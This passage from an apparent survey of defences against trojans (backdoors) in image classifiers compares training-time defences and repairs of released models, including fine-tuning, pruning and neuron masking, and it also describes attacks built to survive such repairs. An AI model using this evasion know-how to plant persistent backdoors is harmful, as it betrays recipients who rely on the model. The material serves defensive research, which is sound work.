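In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) limited the gradients instead of the weights. They found that poisoned examples tend to produce larger gradients than clean ones, pointing in a different direction. The difference in size was greater when they retrained a network that had already learned the clean data, because the network had little error left to correct on the clean examples. They therefore used DP-SGD, which caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise. The algorithm was designed to protect the privacy of people whose data are in the training set.

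The method halved the damage from randomly changed labels and blocked an attack that used one poisoned example to make the model misclassify one chosen image. It was relatively ineffective against a stronger attack on overall accuracy, but Hong and colleagues consider that attack unrealistic. None of these tests used a trigger.

Wang and colleagues later ran DP-SGD against trojans, as a comparison for their own method, NONE. Over 28 combinations of attack, data set and network, it lowered the mean ASR from 93% to 30%. The average is misleading, as their results for ResNet-18 with a single target class show:

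| Data | No defence: accuracy / ASR | DP-SGD: accuracy / ASR | NONE: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.6% / 100.0% | 97.3% / 0.1% | 99.6% / 0.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 94.1% / 100.0% | 52.3% / 100.0% | 93.6% / 1.1% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 96.7% / 99.8% | 55.7% / 90.9% | 96.4% / 0.8% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 89.8% / 99.1% | 40.3% / 29.6% | 86.3% / 0.1% |

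DP-SGD stopped the trojan with a tolerable loss of accuracy only on digits. On CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by 42 points and left the trojan intact. It did better there against an attack in which the target depends on the true class, reducing the ASR from 92% to 12%. But that attack works only if the network can identify the true class, and after DP-SGD it classified barely half the images correctly, so part of the drop in ASR came from the loss of accuracy.

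Clipping limits how much each example can change the weights, but many examples can still change them in the same direction. Images with the same trigger and target label produce similar gradients, which add up across a batch, while random noise tends to average out over many steps. Enough noise to hide the trigger also hides most of what the network needs to learn. In Wang and colleagues' plots of a small network's decision regions, DP-SGD broke up the trojan's flat region but also bent the other boundaries so much that many clean points were misclassified.

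### Mixing the training images

Data augmentation changes the training images at random so that the network cannot rely on incidental details. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) tested two strong forms in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a random rectangle from one image into another and weights their labels by the area each image occupies.

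In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with a 4 × 4 patch as the trigger. Only images of the target class were patched, so the labels stayed correct. Patching 10% of the target class (1% of the training set) gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 57% with ordinary training, 42% with mixup and 23% with CutMix. Clean accuracy rose from 94% to 95% with either method. Patching every image in the target class gave an ASR of 100% with ordinary training and with mixup, but 36% with CutMix.

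In this harsher version, CutMix also raised clean accuracy from 85% to 94%, a gain that Borgnia and colleagues mention in their abstract. The gain mostly reversed damage from the attack. With a patch on every target image, the ordinary network had learned to recognise the class by its patch and did badly on clean images. CutMix brought accuracy back to its level under the milder attack. A trainer whose data are mostly clean should expect a gain of about one point.

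Borgnia and colleagues suggest that CutMix works because its rectangles sometimes cut through the patch, whereas mixup leaves the whole patch visible but fainter. If so, the protection depends on the trigger being small and in one place. Part of a faint pattern spread over the whole image would survive the cut, and they did not test a trigger of this kind. Their figures are also averages of only four runs.

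These results fit with Truong and colleagues' finding that manifold mixup did not help, but they don't carry over to other kinds of poisoning. Borgnia and colleagues tested attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen image without a trigger. Mixup cut the success rate from 90% to 45% and CutMix cut it only to 75%, although CutMix had done better than mixup against the patch. An augmentation's record against data poisoning in general is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work against a trojan. In the same test, strong DP-SGD cut the success rate to 1% and lowered accuracy by about ten points, but an attacker who prepared for it still succeeded 40% of the time.

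### Resetting the neurons a trojan uses

Wang and colleagues observed that a trojaned network gives one label to a whole flat surface of possible inputs. Their method NONE, published in 2022, discourages such surfaces by interrupting training to remove the neurons and images that seem to be responsible, rather than by adding a penalty to the loss.

The usual kind of neuron outputs zero when its total input is negative and passes the total on unchanged when it is positive. If the total is positive for nearly every image, the neuron is effectively linear, because it almost always outputs the total unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that the neurons carrying a trojan behave this way when the trigger is present. During training, NONE therefore repeatedly identifies the neurons that are closest to linear, discards the training images that give them unusual values, resets those neurons to random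 weights, and continues training on the remaining images.

On average, this reduced the ASR from 93% to 1.9% over the same 28 combinations. It increased training time by about 9%. Accuracy on clean data fell by an average of 2.3 points, but by four to six points on the ten ImageNet classes. A trainer would lose this accuracy even if nobody had attacked.

It is hard to say how much of this success comes from removing straight-line behaviour. In the CIFAR-10 tests, NONE found at least 99% of the poisoned images, and at least 98% of the images it flagged were poisoned, so the network trained on almost clean data for much of the run. Wang and colleagues also tested what they call natural trojans, where a pattern in unpoisoned data happens to act as a trigger. With no planted images to find, NONE reduced the ASR by a factor of only 1.75 and left it between 34% and 57%.

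NONE fails against large triggers. On CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide, the ASR after NONE was 1% for a patch 3 pixels wide, 5% for 9 pixels, 32% for 15 and 99.8% for 20. Wang and colleagues regard a 20-pixel trigger as impractical because an administrator would notice it. That is reasonable where people look at the images, but few people look through a million training photographs, and nobody may be watching a camera that feeds a classifier directly.

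### A decoy for the trojan

Trapping and Removing, a decoy method that Zhu and colleagues published in August 2026, lets the trojan form in a part of the network that the trainer later deletes. Before training, the trainer adds a side branch of two or three layers that runs from the input straight to the final classifier, alongside the main network. The branch and the main network train together on the poisoned data. The trainer then removes the branch, which should remove the trojan too.

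The method relies on the trojan being easier to learn than the task. Recognising a cat takes many different features, whereas a fixed patch looks the same in every poisoned image. At the start of training, the gradients reaching the side branch and the main network were about equal. Within six passes over the data, the side branch's gradient on poisoned images was more than 20 times that of the main network for a simple patch, and more than 1,000 times for some other triggers. On clean images, the two gradients stayed equal.

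The side branch alone does not keep the trojan out of the main network, which also learns it as training continues. Without further measures, the mean ASR over five attacks was 91%. Zhu and colleagues therefore add four terms to the loss. Two push the branches towards different features and different predictions. A third keeps the side branch learning in the same direction as in the previous pass, and a fourth discourages each branch from learning what the other has learned. With all four, the mean ASR fell to 0.5%, but leaving out any one raised it to between 30% and 89%. The method also gives more weight in each prediction to the less certain branch, so that the main network can still learn the easy clean images that the side branch learned first.

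The claim that a trojan is simple is compatible with Cinà and colleagues' finding that linear classifiers had to become more complex to learn one, because simplicity here is relative to the rest of what the model learns. A classifier that separates 7s from 1s is very simple, so a trojan adds noticeably to its complexity. A deep network that recognises ten kinds of object is already complicated, and the trojan is one of the simplest things it learns. A general preference for simple solutions can therefore block a trojan in the small classifier, but in the deep network it is likely to harm performance on the main task before it blocks the trojan.

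On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Trapping and Removing reduced the mean ASR over ten attacks from 95% to 0.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.4%. In a timing test on another network, training took 27% longer than usual. Some classes lost more accuracy than others. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, accuracy on aeroplanes, the attacker's target class, was 84.4%, against 90.8% for a network trained on clean data.

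The same experiments show that older defences can become outdated quickly. ASD, a 2023 method that repeatedly divides the training data into trusted and suspect parts, held eight of the ten attacks to an ASR of 7% or less. The ASR was 92% for the other two, Narcissus (2023) and PCBA (2025), which leave every label correct. Zhu and colleagues did not include NONE in the comparison, so its performance against these newer attacks is unknown.

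Zhu and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the decoy. One designed triggers that a network learns slowly, another designed triggers that the side branch resists, and a third made poisoned images resemble clean ones inside the network. ASR never exceeded 2%. Each attacker had tuned the trigger on their own network, and the trigger lost its special properties when the defender trained a new one. An attacker who can influence the training itself could do more, but they do not address that case.

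A more practical weakness is that the defence is sensitive to the size of the side branch. Zhu and colleagues found that every size they tried worked against simple patches and faint overlays. For WaNet, a trigger that slightly warps the image, the ASR was 1.3% with the standard two-block branch, 82% with one block and 80% with three. For a trigger that varies from image to image, the ASR was 1% with two blocks, 86% with one and 65% with three. A branch that is too small fails to learn such triggers reliably, and one that is too large learns them with so much confidence that the weighting rule passes the poisoned images back to the main network. Zhu and colleagues choose the size with a rule based on the structure of the main network, which worked in their tests. They suggest adjusting the branch when new attacks appear, but a trainer who does not know the trigger cannot tell whether the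 branch needs adjusting.

### Why a recipient cannot use these methods

All of these defences work by changing how a network responds to poisoned examples, and the recipient of a trained model has no poisoned examples. In Cinà and colleagues' terms, the supplier has already trained the model with β at 1, and the recipient can no longer choose the λ used in that training. Gradient clipping can't limit the influence of poisoned images that aren't in the recipient's data. CutMix weakens the link between a patch and a label by cutting through patches, but the recipient's clean photographs don't contain any. The recipient can fine-tune with any of the four regularisers in Truong and colleagues' experiment, but they will change only the representations of clean images and may leave the representation of a stop sign stamped with the trigger as it was.

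NONE seems more promising because resetting neurons requires only the weights, but a recipient with only clean data would have little basis for choosing which neurons to reset. When Wang and colleagues compared a trojaned network with a clean one, the trojan neurons stood out only on images with the trigger. The decoy has to be in place before the main network learns the trojan. If a recipient adds a side branch to a released model and trains both on clean data, the branch has no trojan to learn, and removing it leaves the original trojan in place.

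These defences also apply when someone downloads a model and trains it further. For example, a company may fine-tune a clean public model on images collected from the web, some of them poisoned, so that the trojan forms during the company's own training. Zhu and colleagues tested this case with ViT-B/16, a large image network pretrained on ImageNet-1K. Fine-tuning it on data with 10% poisoned images gave an ASR of 97% without the decoy and 0.1% with it, with no loss of accuracy. However, the defence protects only against trojans in the new data, not against one already in the public model.

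A recipient can still ask the supplier how it trained the model. The answer is hard to check from the weights, and a supplier who planted the trojan has no reason to answer truthfully.

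## Ordinary repair of a released model

Someone who suspects a trojan in a downloaded model will probably start with familiar tools, such as fine-tuning on clean data (with or without added weight decay or dropout), deleting weights or neurons that seem to do little, or adding random noise to the weights. None of these requires the trigger. In published tests, the same method has removed one trojan almost completely and left another nearly intact. The difference depends largely on how much the repair disturbs the network before retraining it on clean data.

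### Where fine-tuning works

Truong and colleagues fine-tuned the networks they had trained on poisoned flower photographs and CIFAR-10 images. For retraining, they had set aside 19% of each data set as clean data, about 650 flower photographs or 7,600 CIFAR-10 images. With the black square as the trigger on flowers, retraining cut the ASR from 75% to 8% on ResNet-50, and clean accuracy rose from 88% to 89%. Ordinary mistakes would account for about 3%, so very little of the trojan remained. On NasNet, a different design with about the same accuracy, the ASR fell only from 65% to 18%.

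Retraining worked better still on CIFAR-10. Some trojans started with an ASR as high as 90%, but none exceeded 9% after retraining, whichever network and trigger Truong and colleagues used. However, in a separate test of triggers that cover the whole image, such as faint stripes, the trojan sometimes survived when they made the pattern strong enough for a person to notice.

*Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) reported an earlier success with a network that read handwritten digits, where the trigger was a digit in a printed font. Retraining on handwritten digits reduced the trojan's success rate from over 99% to under 6%, while accuracy fell from 98% to 96%. This was an easy case because a printed 4 looks much like a handwritten one, so training on handwritten 4s probably taught the network to read the printed ones correctly too. A trigger like a yellow square on a stop sign doesn't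 resemble anything in the clean data.

Fine-tuning can also work with much less data. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2023) used about 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, for 100 passes at a learning rate of 0.01. Against four attacks, the ASR fell from 100% to between 4% and 5%, and accuracy fell by four to seven points. For the patch trigger, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 85.9%, which gives a TrojAI fidelity of about 0.88.

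When Karim and colleagues fine-tuned only the final layer in the same experiment, the ASR stayed between 94% and 98%. People who adapt a public model often retrain only that layer because it takes little compute, but they shouldn't expect this to protect them.

Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, found a similar contrast in an encoder, a network that turns images into representations for a separate classifier to use. Training only the classifier left the ASR at 99.8%, but fine-tuning the whole model for one pass over the data reduced it to 12.7%. They also took a trojaned network trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For a patch trigger, the ASR fell from 94.5% to 38% after one pass and 22% after a hundred. Anyone adapting a model to a new task has to fine-tune it anyway, so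 this protection requires no extra training.

### Where fine-tuning fails

Fine-tuning helps less when the recipient wants to use the model for its original task. Sha and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks on a clean version of their training data, which most recipients will never have. After 100 passes, a trojan with a faint overlay as its trigger still had an ASR of 97.8%. Fine-tuning on a new task probably works better because each mistake produces a gradient, and the network starts out making many mistakes on a new task but very few on its original one.

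*Fine-Pruning* reported mixed results as early as 2018, on three networks with different triggers. A particular pair of sunglasses made a face recognition system misidentify the wearer, a noise pattern made a speech network mishear digits, and a sticky note made a traffic sign detector mislabel the sign. The table gives the trojan's success rate after each kind of repair. For traffic signs, any wrong label counted as a success, which makes the attacker's job easier.

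| Network | No repair | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 44% | 13% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 92% | 35% | 29% |

The dormant-neuron explanation is that clean data give a trojan's neurons no gradient. This fits the traffic-sign network well and the speech network partly, but it doesn't fit the face network. There, fine-tuning alone removed the trojan completely without reducing accuracy, even though the trojan neurons were clearly visible as a separate group. Fine-tuning must have changed something else the trojan needed, perhaps in the layers before or after those neurons.

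### Pruning inactive neurons and small weights

If a trojan's neurons are dormant on clean inputs, a recipient can look for them without the trigger. *Fine-Pruning* runs clean examples through the network, records each neuron's average activity in the last convolutional layer, and deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. The first deletions have no effect because those neurons are inactive on both clean and triggered inputs. Later deletions remove the trojan, and eventually accuracy starts to fall. In the three networks, the trojan stopped working only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been deleted. The recipient can't tell when the trojan has stopped working, so they keep deleting neurons until accuracy has dropped by about four points. Fine-tuning then recovers most of the lost accuracy.

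An attacker who expects pruning can make the trojan share neurons with the normal task and leave the inactive neurons as decoys. When *Fine-Pruning* tested this attack on the face network, pruning defeated the trojan only after accuracy had fallen below 23%. On the speech network, pruning enough to match the earlier protection lowered accuracy by 55 points.

Fine-tuning should affect a trojan that shares neurons with the normal task, since clean inputs activate those neurons. Pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced the trojan's success rate to 0% for faces and speech and 37% for traffic signs. But fine-tuning alone left the speech trojan with a 52% success rate, so a trojan can survive fine-tuning even when clean inputs activate its neurons.

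Pruning has done much worse in later tests. *BeniFul* (Li, Zhang and Ma, 2024) tested the combined method on ResNet-34 networks against five attacks. The ASR still averaged 84% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on Tiny ImageNet, and accuracy fell by four to five points. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that, even with 5% clean data, the combined method left two of six CIFAR-10 trojans with an ASR of 100%. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) describes an attack that lets the attacker choose any target class when using the trigger. Pruning dormant neurons reduced its ASR by less than it reduced clean accuracy, however many were removed.

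The recipient can also set the smallest weights to zero, regardless of activity. This makes sense for compressing a model, because small weights usually contribute little. As a defence, it assumes that the trojan's weights are small, but in many networks they are larger than average. *Bounding-box Watermarking* (2024) tested this method on object detectors whose owner had planted a trojan to prove ownership if someone copied the model. Neither deleting small weights nor fine-tuning easily removed the trojan while keeping the detector useful.

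### Fine-tuning with weight decay

Direct tests of general penalties on models that already have a trojan are rare. The most useful test of weight decay (L2 regularisation) is by Lukas and Kerschbaum, who fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks with it against six attacks and stopped each repair once accuracy had fallen by two points. The table shows the ASR before and after repair with clean data equal to 1% or 5% of the training set. Each figure comes from a single run.

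| Trigger | CIFAR-10: before | 1% clean | 5% clean | ImageNet: before | 1% clean | 5% clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 13% | 9% | 97% | 23% | 10% |
| Patch, partly hidden in training | 100% | 12% | 8% | 75% | 66% | 23% |
| Overlay, partly hidden in training | 94% | 45% | 9% | 56% | 44% | 4% |
| Adversarial pattern | 98% | 64% | 13% | 46% | 1% | 1% |
| Reflection | 38% | 6% | 6% | 74% | 1% | 0% |
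| Warping | 29% | 14% | 8% | 20% | 2% | 2% |

These are good results for a method as simple as weight decay, which did better than several more elaborate ones, including pruning. But Lukas and Kerschbaum count a model as repaired only if the attack success rate is 5% or less. With 5% clean data, weight decay met that standard for four of the six attacks on ImageNet and none on CIFAR-10.

It is doubtful that the decay itself did much. With 1% clean data on CIFAR-10, their best settings were a learning rate of 0.001, a penalty coefficient of 0.01 and 1,000 steps. A silent weight, which gets no gradient from clean data, would keep

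(1 − 0.001 × 0.01)^1000 ≈ 0.99

of its value, so it would shrink by 1%, or by about 10% with the usual momentum. On ImageNet the corresponding figures are 0.25% and 2.5%. Shrinkage on that scale can't explain a fall in ASR from 100% to 13%, so most of the credit probably belongs to the fine-tuning. Lukas and Kerschbaum did not run fine-tuning without decay, which would have settled the matter. The coefficient of 0.01 was also the largest they tried, so stronger decay might have done better.

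### L1 penalties and dropout

Tests of L1 penalties as a repair are even harder to find. An L1 penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount, ηλ, at each step, so a silent weight reaches exactly zero instead of repeatedly halving. With the earlier values of η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0005, a silent weight of 0.32 takes 64,000 steps to reach zero, which is 3,200 passes over 2,500 photographs, or about 320 with momentum. A weight a tenth of that size takes a tenth of the time, so L1 should work best on a trojan spread over many small weights. L1 also deletes rare but legitimate features in the same way.

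The closest direct evidence on dropout comes from applying it to a finished model in use, rather than during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues trained trojaned ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-100, then switched off a random share of the outputs from the fourth residual block, a group of layers near the end of the network.

| Share of outputs dropped | Clean accuracy | ASR: patch | ASR: adversarial pattern | ASR: warping |
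|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.5% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 50% | 77.6% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 80% | 65.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| 90% | 55.3% | 99.6% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| 95% | 33.4% | 94.3% | 92.5% | 90.8% |

At every rate, dropout harmed the normal task more than the trojan. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because triggered images activate few features. Redundancy seems a better explanation. If any one of the trojan's features could trigger it, the network would need about 56 for at least one to survive 95% dropout 94% of the time. The normal task, recognising one class among a hundred, requires weighing many weak features against each other, so it suffers at much lower dropout rates.

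This experiment shows that a trojan can be far more redundant than the task, and it is not obvious how fine-tuning with dropout would reduce that redundancy. Li and colleagues did not change the weights, however, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a recipient does this.

### Adding noise to the weights

*Fine-Pruning* suggests, but did not test, a stronger repair in which the recipient adds random noise to the weights and then fine-tunes. Enough noise would erase the original network, and fine-tuning would then amount to training from scratch. Some level of noise must therefore remove the trojan, but how much is an open question.

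Adding random noise to the weights would probably not disable the trojan in the toy classifier from earlier. The trojan consists of 25 weights of 0.32, which together push the logit by 8, and a push of more than 4 changes the label. If the recipient adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 to every weight, the push still averages 8, with a standard deviation of 0.8 × √25 = 4, so it has an 84% chance of staying above 4.

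The effect on clean photographs is much larger. A small colour photograph has 3,072 values, and if their root mean square is 0.5, its norm is about 28. The same noise changes the photograph's logit by about 0.8 × 28 ≈ 22, while a stop sign's logit is normally −4. Fine-tuning on clean photographs can repair this damage, but it gives the trojan's weights no gradient, so they keep the added noise. Adding more noise lowers the trojan's chance of survival towards 50% but no further, because large random weights also respond strongly to the square.

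In a deep network, noise in the early layers also changes the inputs to the trojan's neurons, which may disrupt the trojan more. But the toy example shows why a recipient can't treat a collapse in clean accuracy as proof that the trojan is gone.

### The learning rate

The learning rate explains more of the disagreement between fine-tuning studies than any other setting. Sha and colleagues varied it in plain fine-tuning on the original task. At 0.0001, the ASR was still high after 100 passes, while at 0.001 it fell gradually. At 0.1, a single pass removed the trojan but also reduced clean accuracy.

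A small learning rate keeps the network close to its released weights, where it makes few mistakes on clean data and has little to learn. A large learning rate moves it far from those weights, so it makes many mistakes on clean images and has to relearn the task, this time without poisoned examples. *BaDExpert* (2023), a method for detecting triggered inputs, includes a fine-tuning step that works this way. The step removes trojans best at a learning rate so high that accuracy drops to almost zero in the first pass or two and then recovers. How far accuracy recovers depends on the amount of clean data.

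Other studies found the same trade-off in different settings:

- On CIFAR-10 with 5% clean data, *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) compared rates for the fine-tuning stage of a longer repair. A rate of 0.001 gave the best accuracy but failed against two of the stronger attacks, 0.1 badly damaged accuracy, and 0.01 was the best compromise.
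- In the language model BERT, *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) found that higher rates greatly reduced the ASR but could harm performance on clean text.
- For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, *Perturb and Recover* (2024) tested a modified form of fine-tuning. Rates below 0.000005 left the ASR at about 85%, and 0.00002 already cost a lot of accuracy, so the useful range spanned only a factor of four.

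The right rate depends on the network. The starting rates in *BaDExpert* range from 0.2 for one small-image network to 0.00001 for a ResNet-101 on ImageNet.

A high learning rate can also make a broken model look repaired. World models predict how an environment will respond to an action, and engineers use them to train controllers. *When the World Lies* (2026) fine-tuned a trojaned world model and a clean one in the same way, trained a new controller with each, and compared the controllers' scores. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the trojaned model's controller scored 952 without the trigger and 17 with it. At 0.003, it scored 648 and 670, so the trojan seemed to have gone. But the same treatment reduced the score of the clean model's controller from 957 to 156. With a smaller set of clean data, the trojaned model's controller scored 52 without the trigger and 59 with it, so it was useless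 either way.

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) also gives a mathematical case for high learning rates. It proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a trojan if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount σ in every direction. Such a loss has only one minimum, so the network ends up there wherever it starts. The fastest schedule in the proof uses a learning rate of 1/(σt) at step t, which is high at first and then falls.

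The guarantee helps little with a silent trojan. Clean data add no curvature in the direction of the toy classifier's yellow square, so σ can't exceed the penalty coefficient, λ. At λ = 0.0005, the schedule would start with a learning rate of at least 2,000. Deep networks also aren't convex, so fine-tuning can settle in a minimum that still contains the trojan.

### The amount of clean data

Extra clean data may achieve little with gentle fine-tuning, as Sha and colleagues' result with the entire training set shows. The amount of data matters much more when the repair is more disruptive. They also tested super-fine-tuning, in which the learning rate repeatedly rises to a peak and falls back. With a peak of 0.1, the ASR of the faint overlay fell to 4.4% using 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, but was still 95.4% using 5,000.

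Part of this gap may be due to fewer training steps, since halving the number of images halves the steps in each pass. Raising the peak to 0.3 made the smaller set sufficient against almost all the attacks, but accuracy under the overlay attack fell from 91.9% to 88.1%. A recipient with little clean data can therefore remove many trojans by disturbing the network more, but the network loses some accuracy.

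Removing some trojans takes far more clean data than a recipient is likely to have. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes a trojan that can make a model classify an image as any of ImageNet's thousand classes, using only 2,000 poisoned training images. Removing it completely by fine-tuning with weight decay, while losing no more than two points of accuracy, took about 40% of the clean training set, or 512,466 images. Lukas and Kerschbaum's trojans each had a single target class, and 5% of the clean training set was enough to remove most of those on ImageNet.

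### Differences between attacks and networks

The studies also differ in how firmly the attack planted the trojan. Truong and colleagues poisoned about 2% of the flower images and briefly trained networks pretrained on ImageNet, and their trojans often failed even before the repair. Sha and colleagues poisoned 10% of the images and trained for 200 epochs. The poisoning rate probably isn't the main reason the studies disagree, because Lukas and Kerschbaum, using a stronger repair method of their own, found that heavier poisoning made trojans only slightly harder to remove. On CIFAR-10, removing a trojan planted with 10 poisoned images lowered accuracy by about one point, compared with nearly two points for 2,000 images.

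The kind of trigger seems to matter more. In several of these experiments, patterns spread over the whole image survived when patches did not. Examples are the strongest stripes tested by Truong and colleagues and the faint overlay tested by Sha and colleagues. The reason is not clear. The type of network matters too. Lukas and Kerschbaum found CLIP much harder to repair than ResNet-18, and fully removing the trojan lowered CLIP's accuracy by up to eight points.

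Some attacks are designed to survive fine-tuning, including two of the eight in the *TrojanZoo* benchmark (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). One of them makes triggered images resemble the target class inside the network, instead of only changing the final label, so the trojan can persist when a user replaces the last layer. Lukas and Kerschbaum designed an attack for a supplier who controls the whole training process. The attack confines the trojan to a small share of the weights, and the ASR was at least 75% even after their own stronger repair with 5% clean data. Most tests of ordinary repair use trojans planted through the training data alone, so they may overstate how well it works on a model from a dishonest supplier.

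### Choosing the settings without the trigger

A recipient can't measure the ASR, so they need another way to choose a learning rate. One way is to pick a rate high enough that clean accuracy collapses and then recovers, which is the sign *BaDExpert* relies on.

Lukas and Kerschbaum offer a more direct method. The recipient uses the trusted data to plant a second trojan with a known trigger, finds the settings that remove it with an acceptable loss of accuracy, and applies them to the original model. The recipient can measure how well the settings remove the planted trojan, but not how well they remove the attacker's. Lukas and Kerschbaum tuned every repair on a patch trigger. With 1% clean data on CIFAR-10, the resulting weight decay settings reduced the success rate of the attacker's patch to 13%, but left the overlay at 45% and the adversarial pattern at 64%. A recipient who saw only the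 patch result would have been far too confident about the other two triggers.

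## Removal methods aimed at traces of a trojan

Weight decay, dropout and random noise treat every part of a network alike. More selective repairs look for a trait that trojans tend to have, such as driving a few neurons far above their usual level of activation. These repairs still require no knowledge of the trojan's trigger or target, but they work only if the trojan has that trait. An attacker who controls the training can try to plant a trojan without it, so a repair is harder to evade if trojans need the trait to work than if the trait is merely common.

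Several of the methods below would miss the silent hidden unit from the earlier example, which responds only to the yellow square. These methods work only if real trojans are less cleanly separated from the normal task than that unit is.

### Sensitivity to changes in the weights

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) multiplied the weights and bias of every neuron in a network by factors close to 1, chosen to increase the loss on clean images as much as possible. Trojaned networks then made more mistakes than a clean one, mostly by giving the attacker's target label, even though no image contained the trigger. Their explanation is that a trojan's neurons are nearly inactive on clean images, but slightly larger weights or a larger bias can activate them.

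Their repair, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), deletes the neurons responsible. It gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1, which multiplies the neuron's weights, and looks for the masks that minimise

α × L(m × w, b) + (1 − α) × max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) × w, (1 + ξ) × b)

Here L is the loss on clean images, w and b are the weights and biases, and δ and ξ are perturbations no larger than a limit ε. The first term preserves accuracy, and the second makes the network withstand the worst perturbation. In each iteration, ANP starts from a small random perturbation, moves it one step in the direction that raises the loss, then moves the masks one step in the direction that lowers the whole objective. At the end it deletes every neuron whose mask is below a threshold. A ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so there are few masks to learn and a small clean set is enough.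 Rescaling weights has no effect before batch normalisation, so in networks that use it, ANP perturbs the scale and shift that follow the normalisation.

With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) reduced the mean attack success rate over six attacks from 98% to 1.2%, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.02 reduced the mean attack success rate to 3.0%, but accuracy fell by seven points. ANP's main advantage in this test was the smaller loss of accuracy on the normal task.

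Later tests produced very different results for the same attack. On CIFAR-10, a common trigger that blends a faint image into the whole picture had an ASR after ANP of 0.5% in Wu and Wang's experiment, 0.9% in that of Li and colleagues and 3.8% in that of Karim and colleagues. The ASR was 17% in *UNIT* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) and 91% in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper from *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. The last two teams gave ANP five times as much clean data as the others, so a shortage of data can't explain the failures, but the settings may. Li and colleagues tuned each defence to perform best against different attacks, whereas Iwahana and colleagues used one pruning threshold for all the attacks on a data set. A recipient who can't measure the ASR can't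 tune a defence as Li and colleagues did.

ANP would also miss a fully silent unit. Suppose the unit's bias is −3 and its only non-zero weights are on the pixels of the yellow square, so its total input on any clean photograph is −3. If ε is 0.4, the bias can rise only to −1.8, and the unit still outputs zero. Its mask has no effect on the loss and stays at 1, so ANP does not prune the unit. A trojan can therefore work without being sensitive to changes in the weights.

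### Perturbing the image instead

Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, found two practical weaknesses in ANP. With only ten clean images, the perturbed network no longer favoured the target label, so ANP couldn't tell which neurons to delete. In small networks, deleting a whole neuron also removed too much of the normal task. Their method, adversarial weight masking (AWM), gives every weight its own mask and perturbs the images rather than the neurons. It minimises

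α × L(x; m × w) + β × max over Δ of L(x + Δ; m × w) + γ × ‖m‖₁

where Δ is a single pattern added to every clean image x, and ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the masks. In each round, AWM looks for the pattern that most increases the loss. If the sum of its absolute pixel values exceeds a limit τ, AWM scales the pattern down to that limit, a step called clipping. It then adjusts the masks so that the network classifies the images correctly both with and without the pattern. The last term is an L1 penalty, which pushes masks towards zero. The masks can remain fractional, so there is no pruning threshold to choose.

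This approach can find the silent unit because the yellow square is a possible Δ. Its absolute pixel values add up to 25, far below the usual limit of 1,000. AWM is therefore partly a search for the trigger, though it doesn't need to recover the exact pattern.

Chai and Chen tested what each part contributes by removing it. The table averages their results over five attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Their ASR counts triggered images that already belong to the target class, so it would be about 10% for a network without a trojan.

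| Version of AWM | 200 clean images: accuracy / ASR | 10 clean images: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84.5% / 12.1% | 75.1% / 9.8% |
| No L1 term | 84.0% / 11.3% | 72.5% / 13.7% |
| No clipping | 81.8% / 27.2% | 63.6% / 20.6% |
| Neither | 81.0% / 25.9% | 69.8% / 30.0% |

Removing the clipping did much more harm than removing the L1 penalty. Without a limit, the search can produce a pattern too large to resemble any plausible trigger, and the masks are then fitted to images the network will never see. The L1 penalty made almost no difference with 200 images, and the ASR was slightly lower without it. With ten images the penalty helped somewhat, probably because so few examples leave many masks undetermined. Most of AWM's success therefore comes from the adversarial pattern, with a smaller contribution from the L1 penalty.

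The complete method removed all five trojans using one clean image per class, but accuracy fell from about 88% to 75%. It also did worse on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, where Karim and colleagues measured ASRs of 28% to 41% after AWM and 16% to 82% after ANP.

### Sharp minima

Training ends near a minimum of the loss, which is called sharp if the loss rises steeply as the weights move away from it. Karim and colleagues conjecture that a network reaches a sharper minimum when it has to learn both a task and a trojan. They measured the largest curvature of the loss on clean CIFAR-10 images, which was about 20 for a clean network and between 564 and 716 for networks with four different trojans. Fine-tuning the whole network removed most of each trojan and brought the curvature below 5.

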